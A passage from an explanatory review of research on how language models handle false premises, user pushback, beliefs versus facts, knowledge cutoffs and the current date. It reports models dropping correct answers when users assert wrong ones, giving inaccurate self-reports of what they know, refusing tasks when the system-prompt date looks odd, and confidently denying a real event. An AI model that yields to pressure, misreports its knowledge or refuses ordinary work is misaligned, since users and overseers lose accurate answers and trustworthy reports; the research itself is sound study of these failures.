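Suppose a new prompt raises F from 2 to 4 but lowers T from 5 to 4. The overall score falls from 4.61 to 4.00. Something like this happened in their experiments. Methods that caught more false premises usually also rejected more true ones, and simply asking the model to answer gave the best overall score. (The formula treats a missed falsehood and a needless correction as equally bad, which may be wrong for medical questions.)

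One study traced the problem to fact-checking. When Gemini 3 Flash checked premises from questions about cancer one by one, without documents or search, it rejected 93 percent of the false ones but also 67 percent of the true ones. Direct questions therefore have their own bias, toward rejection, and a model that answers "no" does not always know that the claim is false.

### Does the model fail to use what it has?

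Perhaps the model computes that the premise is false, but this has too little effect on the reply. Davide and Collovà looked for evidence of this with a lens, a method that converts a model's intermediate activations into scores for words. The model Minerva gave 29 wrong answers, and for 25 of them the right word was among the ten highest-scoring words in the later layers. Removing the direction for the false word from those layers corrected 11 of the 25 answers, while removing a random direction corrected none.

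The right word was therefore available, and the false word was helping to keep it out of the reply. But the model may not have detected an error, because "Paris" could score highly after "capital of France" through association alone, even if nothing in the model registered a conflict with "London".

Davide and Collovà also trained a probe to detect false premises, and it reached 77 percent accuracy at its best layer. Removing the probe's direction corrected no answers, so they conclude that the model does not use the information the probe detects. This doesn't follow, because they removed the direction only in later layers, where the probe's accuracy was about 61 percent. Besides, removing a signal that a premise is false should make a correction less likely, so the more natural test would be to strengthen the signal.

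*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on questions that people had posted on Reddit, taken from the CREPE dataset. Classifiers that used the models' confidence in their answers detected false premises with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, which is close to chance. Probes on the activations reached 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of the question. The activations thus contain some information about these premises that the models' confidence doesn't reflect, but not much.

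Wagner then tested whether this information could improve the replies of Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones:

| Policy | False premises challenged | Sound premises challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Always ask the model to point out false assumptions | 74% | 57% |
| Ask only when the probe suggests a problem | 42% | 14% |

The instruction made the model challenge premises fairly indiscriminately, and the probe made it more selective. If 13 percent of questions have false premises, as Wang and colleagues estimate, about 16 percent of the model's challenges would be justified with the instruction and 31 percent with the probe, so most challenges would be mistaken in both cases.

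*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about claims of hidden knowledge. A model that gives "true" a probability of 0.99 for true statements and 0.90 for false ones would call every statement true, although its output probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. The paper attributes most of the apparent advantage of probes to poor calibration of this general kind. Correcting the output could recover all but 0.008 to 0.076 of AUROC. There may be stronger cases of hidden knowledge, since *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that identifies invented places perfectly without producing a refusal.

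### What happens when the user speaks again?

A false claim can also arrive after the model has already given the right answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, a paper from October 2026, studied this case with short trivia questions. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 questions correctly. The user then sent a second message, and Tran varied its content while keeping the first turn the same:

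| Second message | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 5 | 0 |
| Says the answer is correct and asks again | 8 | 2 |
| Says the answer is wrong, with no alternative | 71 | 12 |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 30 | 0 |

The model had produced those 119 answers without help, but a plausible wrong answer in the user's message replaced 77 of them. Adding an accusation made the wrong answer less effective. Plainly stating the right answer corrected 57 of the 81 errors. Tran concludes that a specific answer in the user's message moves the model toward that answer, while an accusation alone mainly makes the model's answer unstable.

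Tran also followed four measures that researchers use as signs of a model's confidence. One is the confidence the model states when asked. Another is likelihood, which is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. P(True) is the probability that the model chooses "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The fourth is a logistic-regression probe that reads the last layer's activations, averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran trained it to predict whether the first-turn answers were right and then froze it, so any later change in its score comes from the activations. The average changes from the first turn to the second were as follows:

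| Second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Frozen probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The measures move in different directions, so they can't all measure a single degree of belief. The frozen probe's score also rose by 0.38 on answers that were wrong and stayed wrong after the user asked again. Tran takes this as evidence that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. But the score also rose when wrong answers became right and fell when right answers became wrong, as a truth probe's should. The probe may partly track truth and also rise when the model repeats its answer. On questions the probe had not been trained on, the rise for persistent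 errors remained in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Llama-3-8B, but not in four other models.

When the model abandoned a right answer because the user challenged it and offered a wrong one, P(True) fell by about 0.85. The model gave the user's answer but usually rejected it when asked separately whether it was true.

### Correcting a belief when nobody asked

Models also make the opposite error of correcting a user's false belief instead of acknowledging that the user holds it. Suzgun and colleagues tested 24 models on 13,000 questions about facts and beliefs in a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models verified true statements with 91.1 percent accuracy and false ones with 91.5 percent. But they were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a user's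 belief if it was false than if it was true.

James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that they believe people use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks what fraction they believe people use. The right answer is 10 percent, because the question is about the user's belief, but the model explains that the idea is a myth. Such unrequested corrections can do harm. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, mentions medical diagnosis. A doctor may need to know what a patient believes even when the belief is false.

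Models can correctly report that a user holds a false belief, but how often they do so depends on whether the prompt tells them to check facts. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open models on questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", using 18 expressions of belief. For false claims introduced by "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain", the models correctly answered "yes" 48.3 percent of the time. Telling them not to check facts raised this to 80.7 percent, and telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 percent. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, because the models answer whether X is true instead of whether the user believes it.

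### Agreement, form or a weak signal?

The most familiar explanation is that training rewards agreement. In earlier work that Tran cites, Sharma and colleagues traced models' tendency to agree with users partly to human ratings that favour agreement. This fits the finding that acceptance of false claims grows as the user presupposes them more strongly. It may also explain why "I think that's wrong" was enough to unsettle 71 right answers.

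But a general drive to agree would lead a model to say yes when a user asks "Do I believe that X?", and that prediction is wrong. Such a drive also doesn't easily explain Minerva's results, since a user who openly asserts a falsehood expresses the belief at least as clearly as one who assumes it in a question about population.

The explanation that the model responds to the form of the question fits both cases better. A question about population usually gets a number as its answer, and a doubtful claim followed by a yes-or-no question looks like a request for a fact-check. In both cases the model gives the usual kind of reply, whether or not the user needs it. This would also explain why one added instruction changes the results by more than 30 points, although the model's knowledge stays the same.

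A weak internal signal explains why models challenge so many sound premises once told to look for false ones. It can't be the main reason for the London answer, because the fact is easy and the model states it when asked. It matters more for obscure or subtle premises, which a model would often misjudge even if it checked them.

Form and training are harder to separate, because training can change how a model responds to a given form of question. Arena, a platform that compares models, infers from the Claude results on BullshitBench that developers can train models to challenge nonsense. That is plausible, but Claude differs from its competitors in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would give the same loaded questions to a base model and to the assistant trained from it. If the base model accepted the false claims just as often, rewards for agreement could not be the main cause. Davide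 and Collovà propose this comparison for Minerva, whose base model is public, but have not run it.

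## Does a model know where its knowledge ends and what year it is?

Language models can identify the limit of their knowledge and the current year only roughly, and the result depends on the test. Models often give the wrong date when asked for their training cutoff, but many stop answering questions about events that happened after roughly the true cutoff. The year a model gives as the current one can also differ from the year its verb tenses imply.

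A model's training cutoff and the present date both matter when it judges the true statement that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. A model whose data ends in June can disregard its lack of any record of the release only if it recognizes that its cutoff came before September. It must also recognize that September 1 has passed, or it will think the user has mistaken a future event for a past one. Google's Gemini 3 once rejected the correct year in much this way. A model also needs the present date to work out which month "last month" refers to.

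Suppose a claim is about an event after a model's training cutoff, but the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to its data extending past the event. If the data did extend that far, the model would have a record of a real event with a probability of 0.98. Its coverage is then 0.4 × 0.98, or about 0.39. With that coverage, a missing record lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.38, when it should stay at 0.5.

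A model can't learn its cutoff date the way it learns other facts, because hardly any text written before the cutoff mentions it. Either the model infers the date from where its knowledge becomes sparse, or the developer supplies it in post-training or in the system prompt, a text placed before every conversation. Developers also use system prompts to correct specific errors. The programmer Simon Willison noted in April 2026 that the prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and took office on January 20, 2025. Without that sentence, the model would deny that he was president, because of its cutoff and because it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

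### Stated, self-reported and measured cutoffs

A developer's stated cutoff describes the training data, not what the model retained. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured what models retained in *LLMLagBench*, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They chose questions whose answers would have been hard to predict, such as the date of an actor's death. They told the models to reply "I don't know" instead of speculating, and another language model graded each reply from 0 to 2 against the correct answer. An algorithm then searched the grades in date order for abrupt drops in the average.

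| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
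| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

Four of these six models gave a date that was too early, in one case by almost three years. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and people often quoted that date. GPT-OSS may have learned it as the usual answer when a model is asked for its cutoff.

Several models have more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model was first trained on data up to early 2023, then updated with more limited data.

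Their own results make this doubtful. In at least eleven models from nine companies, a drop falls on February 19 or February 26, 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have stopped collecting data within a week of each other. A shared cause is more plausible: the questions may have become harder at that point, or the web may have changed. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) found that the accuracy of several models began to fall faster after September 2021. They suggest, as one explanation, that more websites blocked the programs that collect training data after ChatGPT appeared. Harder questions can't fully explain the drops, because Grok-4's average stayed at about 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024. The last drop in each model is better evidence of a cutoff, since its date varies from model to model.

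Models' forecasts also get sharply worse for questions from after their knowledge cutoffs. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. The models averaged 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs, even though the researchers had told them to ignore what they knew, and 0.24 on later questions. Human forecasters scored 0.232 and 0.243 on the same two sets, so the later questions were barely harder. The jump came in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and in January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a change in the world at one particular time can't explain it.

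The questions a model declines often show where its knowledge ends more accurately than the cutoff date it states. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 as its cutoff, but it declined 47 percent of questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, and 95 percent of questions about later events. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 percent after its last drop. A model that doesn't represent its cutoff date could still produce this pattern if it refuses by default and familiar names switch the refusal off, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other models still answered most questions after their drops. GPT-OSS 120B declined 32 percent, and the small Gemma 3 4B declined 13 percent.

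### Why are the last months before a cutoff thin?

Like Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has reliable knowledge that ends months before its training data does. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* gives January 2025 for the knowledge and July 2025 for the data. Part of the reason is again that people had not yet written much about the latest events when the data ended.

Text about recent events competes with older text. Web pages are not all corrected as soon as a fact changes, and *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this delay temporal inertia. If 10,000 pages name a company's former chief executive and 300 name the successor, who took over two months before the training cutoff, a model that went by frequency alone would name the successor about 3 percent of the time.

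Recent training data also contains a lot of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date up to which a model knows a particular source. As Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) explains, they collected versions of the same documents from different dates and looked for the date after which a model predicted the text less well. In many cases the effective cutoff was much earlier than the stated one. They could trace the causes in Olmo, whose training data Ai2 publishes. A new crawl of the web picks up many outdated pages, and the software that removes near-duplicates may keep an old version of a page and discard the new one.

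News of an event can also enter the training data before the details do. On June 12, 2025, Vietnam's parliament voted to reduce the country's 63 provinces to 34, effective July 1. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, point out that a model whose data ended between those dates may have learned about the reform but not which province a given ward now belongs to. A missing record from such a period is weak evidence against a claim, even though the claim dates from before the cutoff.

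Anthropic gives June 2026 as both the end of the training data and the limit of reliable knowledge for the newer Claude Fable 5.1. If the last months are really covered as well as earlier ones, Anthropic must have done something to compensate, perhaps giving recent text more weight in training.

### Can a model tell which facts it knows?

Financial researchers often test whether a model can predict prices by running it on past dates, but the test is worthless if the model has already learned the outcomes. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built the FinDendro benchmark to examine this problem. It contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation and unemployment figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions.

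One version of each question asks for the value, such as the inflation rate in June 2023, and usually offers four options. Another offers every value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once with an admission that the model is guessing. Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model could do well by repeating the previous value. Qian and colleagues therefore measured knowledge on 1,340 controlled facts, which exclude the figures for which that strategy works. The scoring also gives no advantage to a model that always answers that the Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged. Guessing gets about 27 percent of the 1,340 right.

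| Model | Controlled facts right | All facts it claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it says it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on the others, so these claims are informative. But GPT-5 was also right on 61 percent of the facts it said it did not know, more than twice the rate expected from guessing.

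That figure combines two different periods. GPT-5's knowledge, its claims to know things and OpenAI's stated cutoff all end in the third quarter of 2024. The model disclaimed nearly every controlled fact from after that quarter and got 33 percent of them right, not much better than guessing. It disclaimed 46 percent of the controlled facts from before that quarter and got 75 percent of those right. So GPT-5 located the end of its knowledge well but wrongly disclaimed many earlier facts.

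The model may not be entirely wrong to deny knowing an answer it can pick out. It said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51. Somebody who remembered only that the price was in the mid-fifties might do the same, and would be right to deny knowing it to the cent. Such partial memory would explain why the gap between correct answers and claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59 percent right and claimed to know 5 percent, and much smaller for interest rate decisions, which have only three possible outcomes. Whether the memory is partial or exact makes no difference to the financial researchers, who need the model not to have learned the price at all.

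Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff of December 2023, but its answers included claims of knowledge until the first quarter of 2023. The gap between knowledge and claims was still six or seven quarters under a different threshold for where knowledge ends. But Pęzik and colleagues found that the same model's performance on news questions held up until 2023. The model may have retained major news better than share prices and exchange rates, which few texts repeat, and this would explain both results. If so, no single cutoff date would be right for every subject.

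### Two versions of the current year

A model's cutoff is the earliest that the current date could be. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to test which year models treat as the current one.

The first uses grammar. People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2050 there will", so the verb a model predicts after "In [year] there" reveals whether it treats the year as past. For each year y, the researchers added up the probabilities of the past forms and of the present and future forms:

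past(y) = P(was) + P(were)

future(y) = P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

The associative current year is the first y for which future(y) is greater than past(y). If the past sum were 0.6 and the future sum 0.3 for 2022, and the past sum were 0.3 and the future sum 0.6 for 2023, the associative year would be 2023. The five verbs together account for over 90 percent of the probability on average, so leaving out other words has little effect on the result.

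In 13 base models, the associative year was off by an average of 0.85 years from the year the training data ended. The method of Cheng and colleagues, which uses the probability a model assigns to dated text, was off by 2.71 years. The associative year was exactly right for four models and too early for eight of the other nine, as one would expect if the data contain little text from the final months. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years, and gave the absurd result of January 2029 for one model.

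The other measure is the declarative current year, the year a model gives when asked, averaged over ten wordings of the prompt. Base models do poorly on this measure. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between wordings. After the first stage of post-training, it always answered 2023, the year its data ended.

The two years come from different parts of training. Counting how often each year appears with each tense in OLMo2's pre-training data gave associative years close to the model's own, and both shifted to later years when training switched to a newer collection of text. The declarative year depended on post-training. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the post-training data, the model answered 2223. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, it still gave a consistent answer, 2021. Apparently, learning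 to follow instructions was enough to make the answer consistent, and the years in the data determined which year the model gave.

The internal mechanisms differ too. For the associative year, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's activations at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt with a different year changed the tense to match that year. The model seems to look up the tense that goes with 1960 much as it looks up the country Palembang is in. The researchers found no comparable mechanism for the declarative year. When they switched off components a few layers at a time, the ones that mattered varied with the wording of the question. The most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time.

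### What does a stated date change?

Many developers put the current date in the system prompt, but this may not change which year the model treats as the present when it chooses verb tenses. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by prompting a version of OLMo2-1B with the sentence "The current year is", followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. They had trained the model with such a sentence. It named the stated year in 94.6 percent of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7 percent and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. For example, if the prompt gave 1988 as the current year, the model would name 1988 but still use past-tense verbs for 2021.

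More recent models did better, though not consistently:

| Model | Names the stated year | Associative year matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The problem is probably less serious in ordinary use than the figure of 1.7 percent makes it look. Nobody tells a deployed model that the year is 1900 or 2250, and the usual correction is only a year or two past the cutoff. OLMo2-1B's associative year did match the prompt when the prompt gave 2029. But it didn't match for 2017, 2041 or 2058, so the model wasn't simply following the prompt when the year was nearby.

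Post-training on data with shifted years moved the declarative year almost perfectly, but the associative year matched its target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights directly could move either year, but not both at once. After an edit aimed at tense, one model's associative year was 1988, but its declarative year was still 2023. An edit aimed at the declarative year changed that year but not the associative one.

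Stating a past date has a similar effect on what models claim to know. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict values as of the end of the previous month, the share of facts it claimed to already know fell from 39 to 1 percent, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76 to 75 percent. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that models told their knowledge ended earlier also often failed to keep later historical events out of their answers.

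A model can also have newer information and fail to use it. Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models on Vietnam's new provinces and found that at least 20 had information about the reform. When a question gave an old address and no date, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this share to as much as 100 percent. An old address does suggest that the question is about the old provinces, so answering with them by default is not entirely unreasonable. The position of the date also mattered. With reasoning switched off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 percent of their answers. Putting the same date in the question worked better for most models.

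The date in the system prompt also affects answers that have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (November 2026), Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh tested six models on general knowledge, arithmetic, programming and following instructions, changing only the date. Replacing one date between 2024 and 2026 with another changed whether the answer was right in a median of 6.6 percent of cases. Moving the date by one day did so in 4.3 percent. Average scores barely moved because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Changing how many questions the computer processed at once had about the same effect as moving the date by a day, so most of the effect probably comes from sensitivity to any small change in the input, not from reasoning about time.

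Two Llama models reacted more strongly to some dates far from the present. Their system prompts print a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the current date. A search for the most disruptive dates found some, in years such as 1963 and 3846, that lowered scores by up to 36.5 percentage points. Much of the loss came from refusals, and one reply included the objection that "the knowledge cutoff date is December 2023, and the current year is 3846". In the smaller model, moving the printed cutoff to before 1941 removed most of the loss from the dates in 1941 and 1963, which suggests that the model compares the two dates. But moving the cutoff to the year 3000 also removed 40 to 61 percent of that loss, even though those dates were still before the cutoff. The year alone doesn't explain the larger model's behaviour either. With the day fixed at July 14, no year from 1 to 9999 lowered its score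 on the arithmetic or general knowledge test by more than 5.2 points.

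## What can a model say, without searching, about an event after its cutoff?

Without searching, a model can say how plausible a claim about an event after its cutoff is and whether anything it has learned rules the claim out, but it usually can't say whether the event happened. In January 2026, two popular chatbots nevertheless denied an event that had taken place.

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, on January 3, 2026. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked four chatbots why the United States had done so. ChatGPT's reply, which CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) quotes, began "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question, and that any sensational claims the user had seen "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". According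 to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT also put the "confusion" down to sensational headlines and social media, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake. The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a training cutoff of September 2024. (Two days later it searched the web and answered the same question correctly.)

Both replies challenged the premise of a loaded question and explained how the user might have been misled, but the premise was true. If it had been false, the replies would have looked excellent. A benchmark made up only of false premises would count them as successes, because they look just like the replies of a model that has noticed an error.

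Some suspicion was reasonable that day, because fake photographs were circulating alongside the true report that U.S. forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from Europe's public broadcasters, describes viral fakes that showed guards leading him across an airfield. The US government had released no photographs of him in custody. A model without search had no record of the capture or the photographs.

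### What remains when there is no record

A model's training data doesn't cover events after its cutoff, so the lack of a record doesn't make a claim about such an event any more or less likely to be true. The model has to estimate how likely the claim is from what it learned about the world before the cutoff.

What a model knew from before its cutoff gave it reasons both to doubt and to believe that the United States had captured Maduro. The United States very rarely seizes a foreign leader, so the capture was improbable in any given month. But it had captured Manuel Noriega, the ruler of Panama, after invading that country in 1989, and it had charged Maduro himself with drug offences in 2020. The model therefore had no basis for flatly denying the capture.

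Perplexity's reply included the statement that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and CJR calls the answer technically accurate for that reason. This seems generous, because the reply also stated, with no date attached, that no such invasion had happened. Facts that were true at the cutoff become less certain as time passes. If a proportion h of facts of some type stops being true each year, the probability that one of them is still true after t years is

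P(still true) = (1 − h)^t

If 10 percent of presidents in a position like Maduro's lose office each year, the probability that he was still in office after the roughly 1.3 years from September 2024 to January 2026 would be 0.9^1.3, or about 0.87. A country's capital has almost no chance of changing in a given year, so a model can safely go on answering "Canberra" for years. A share price, however, is almost certain to change within a day.

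Training data can also contain plans for events after the cutoff, which are easy to confuse with events that have happened. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) gives a useful rule for keeping them apart. A model may state that an event was scheduled, planned or announced, if people could have known this before the cutoff, but not that the event took place. For example, a model whose data ends in October 2023 could have learned that the Paris Olympics would open with a parade of boats on the Seine in July 2024. It would then have a reason to doubt a user who describes the opening ceremony in a stadium, but it could not check how many people watched from the riverbanks. Plans also change. A model whose data ended in 2019 would have learned that Tokyo was to host the Olympics in 2020, but they took place in 2021.

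### Which false claims can a model still refute?

A model can refute a post-cutoff claim if the claim conflicts with something that an event after the cutoff could not have changed, or is very unlikely to have changed. The following claims are all false:

| Claim | What the model can check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2024 US election, Trump won 312 electoral votes and Harris won 246. | There are only 538 electoral votes, and these add up to 558. | Refuted |
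| The electors voted on December 10, 2024. | A law passed in 2022 puts the vote on December 17. | Almost certainly false |
| In March 2026, CERN announced a force that acts only on particles moving faster than 90 percent of the speed of light. | In relativity, a particle has no absolute speed. | The force is very unlikely to exist |
| The Juno spacecraft found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. | Astronomers have watched the storm for centuries, but storms can end. | Improbable |
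| Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on October 1, 2026. | Nothing | No result |

The claims about CERN and Jupiter come from a collection of about ten thousand false facts that a language model wrote for *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026). In the CERN example, a model should judge the force and its announcement separately. Physics is a strong reason to doubt the force but a much weaker reason to doubt the announcement, because scientists sometimes announce things that turn out to be wrong. In 2011, physicists reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and later traced the result to faulty equipment. A model that had used physics to deny that the report was made would have been mistaken, even though the neutrinos had not traveled faster than light.

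Laws are weaker constraints than arithmetic, since governments can change or break them. The legal date for the electors' vote reliably predicts when they will vote because officials routinely follow it. But an argument that the United States could not lawfully seize a sitting president would have led to a wrong prediction about what happened in Caracas.

The release date of Fable 5.1 is the most ordinary of these claims, and no check works on it. Much misinformation is similarly ordinary, since distorting real information is more common than inventing it. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined and mostly rated false or misleading. About 34 percent manipulated information, while 12 percent fabricated it.

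### How well does general knowledge work?

Guo and colleagues also tested how well a model can judge claims about events it has not learned about. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model whose training data ends in October 2023, and eight subjects that had been in the news since then, such as the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and Iran's missile attack on Israel. GPT-4o wrote 240 false claims about these subjects, and the researchers compiled 40 true claims of similar length from news outlets, official sites and Wikipedia.

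They first asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each false claim and to name the basis of its verdict. It had four options, and its answers for the 240 claims were as follows:

- specific facts recalled from training (1 claim);
- general knowledge of the topic, such as that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips in people (122 claims);
- a familiar pattern, such as a standard conspiracy theory (9 claims);
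- no reliable basis (108 claims).

In separate runs, the model rated how believable each of the 280 claims was, from 1 to 7. Each prompt described one of 50 American adults, and the model gave the rating as that person. The profiles came from real people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. The outcome is the discernment gap, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

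The model's ratings for the 40 true claims averaged 4.03. Its ratings for false claims averaged about 2.76 when it reported general knowledge about them, 1.27 points below the true claims, and 3.75 when it reported no basis, only 0.28 points below. The averages for the true claims and for the false claims with no basis were both close to 4, the middle of the scale. A model that suspended judgement would produce ratings like these.

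The personas make it hard to conclude that GPT-4o-mini was suspending judgement. It was estimating what a particular American would find believable, which could differ from what it would say if asked directly. An average near 4 can also result from many high and low ratings that cancel out.

The model itself labels the basis for each verdict, and such self-reports can be unreliable. Qian and colleagues found that two Qwen models kept claiming to know economic facts up to 2024, although their accuracy was near chance for the whole period. But in this experiment the labels predicted the ratings, so they contain some information. They also varied sensibly between subjects. In the full set of 800 false claims, from which the researchers drew the 240, the model reported no basis for its verdict on 55 to 63 percent of the claims about the bridge, the Olympics, Iran's attack and Project 2025, a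 conservative plan for the US government. It did so for only 17 percent of those about the World Economic Forum, which had attracted conspiracy theories long before the cutoff.

Some of the true claims were not really about later events. Project 2025 began in 2022, and one of the five claims about it concerns a book first published in 1981. Other claims matched published plans, such as the location of the Olympic ceremony. If GPT-4o-mini had learned some of these facts, it would be even worse at judging events new to it than the gap of 0.28 suggests. *FutureBench* (2026) avoids this problem in a test of how models use supplied texts. It checks which of its 1,802 questions about events from November 2024 to April 2026 each model can answer without any text, instead of inferring from the date that the model can't know the answer.

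### Can a model judge a claim by its style?

If a model can't check what a claim describes, it might still learn something from how the claim is written. Guo and colleagues sorted the persuasion strategies in their collection of fact-checked claims into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion were the most common, each in about 65 percent of claims. The researchers then put one of four briefings in front of the rating task:

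- An accuracy prompt asked whether the claim was accurate, to the best of the model's knowledge.
- A strategy briefing explained the 13 groups, how common each one is and which tend to occur together. The model also had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it.
- A reminder explained that a persuasion strategy "describes how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true", and told the model to assess plausibility separately from style.
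- The full briefing combined the strategies and the reminder.

They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average ratings below cover the 40 true claims and only those false claims for which each model reported no basis, 108 for GPT-4o-mini and 105 for Gemini:

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini: true | False | Gap | Gemini 2.5 Flash: true | False | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
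| None | 4.03 | 3.75 | 0.28 | 5.26 | 4.38 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy prompt | 3.89 | 3.65 | 0.24 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Reminder | 4.19 | 3.78 | 0.41 | 5.45 | 4.17 | 1.29 |
| Strategies | 4.20 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 4.82 | 4.38 | 0.44 |
| Full briefing | 4.69 | 3.03 | 1.66 | 5.40 | 3.44 | 1.96 |

Asking GPT-4o-mini to think about accuracy had no effect on the gap between its ratings of true and false claims, as one would expect if it had no relevant knowledge. The full briefing increased that gap almost sixfold, though it contained no information about the events. But when Gemini received the strategies without the reminder, it rated true claims lower but not false ones, which halved its gap. It apparently treated persuasive wording as a sign of falsehood even when the claim was true. Gemini's training data runs to January 2025, so it could have learned about the events, but it had no basis for judging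 the false claims because GPT-4o had only just invented them.

The briefing would probably help less elsewhere. GPT-4o wrote 192 of the 240 false claims using the same list of strategies, or a longer version of it, as a guide, so the briefing showed the evaluator what to look for in them. Many of the true claims, by contrast, are dry statements of dates and figures, such as the minute a ship lost electrical power. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only AI-generated falsehoods.

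They also gave the briefings to 749 American adults. The full briefing did not significantly improve their discernment overall, but it improved it by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics. Their average rating of true claims was about 5.1 under every briefing.

Style is legitimate evidence if it differs between true and false claims. Observing a feature of style multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

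P(feature | true) / P(feature | false)

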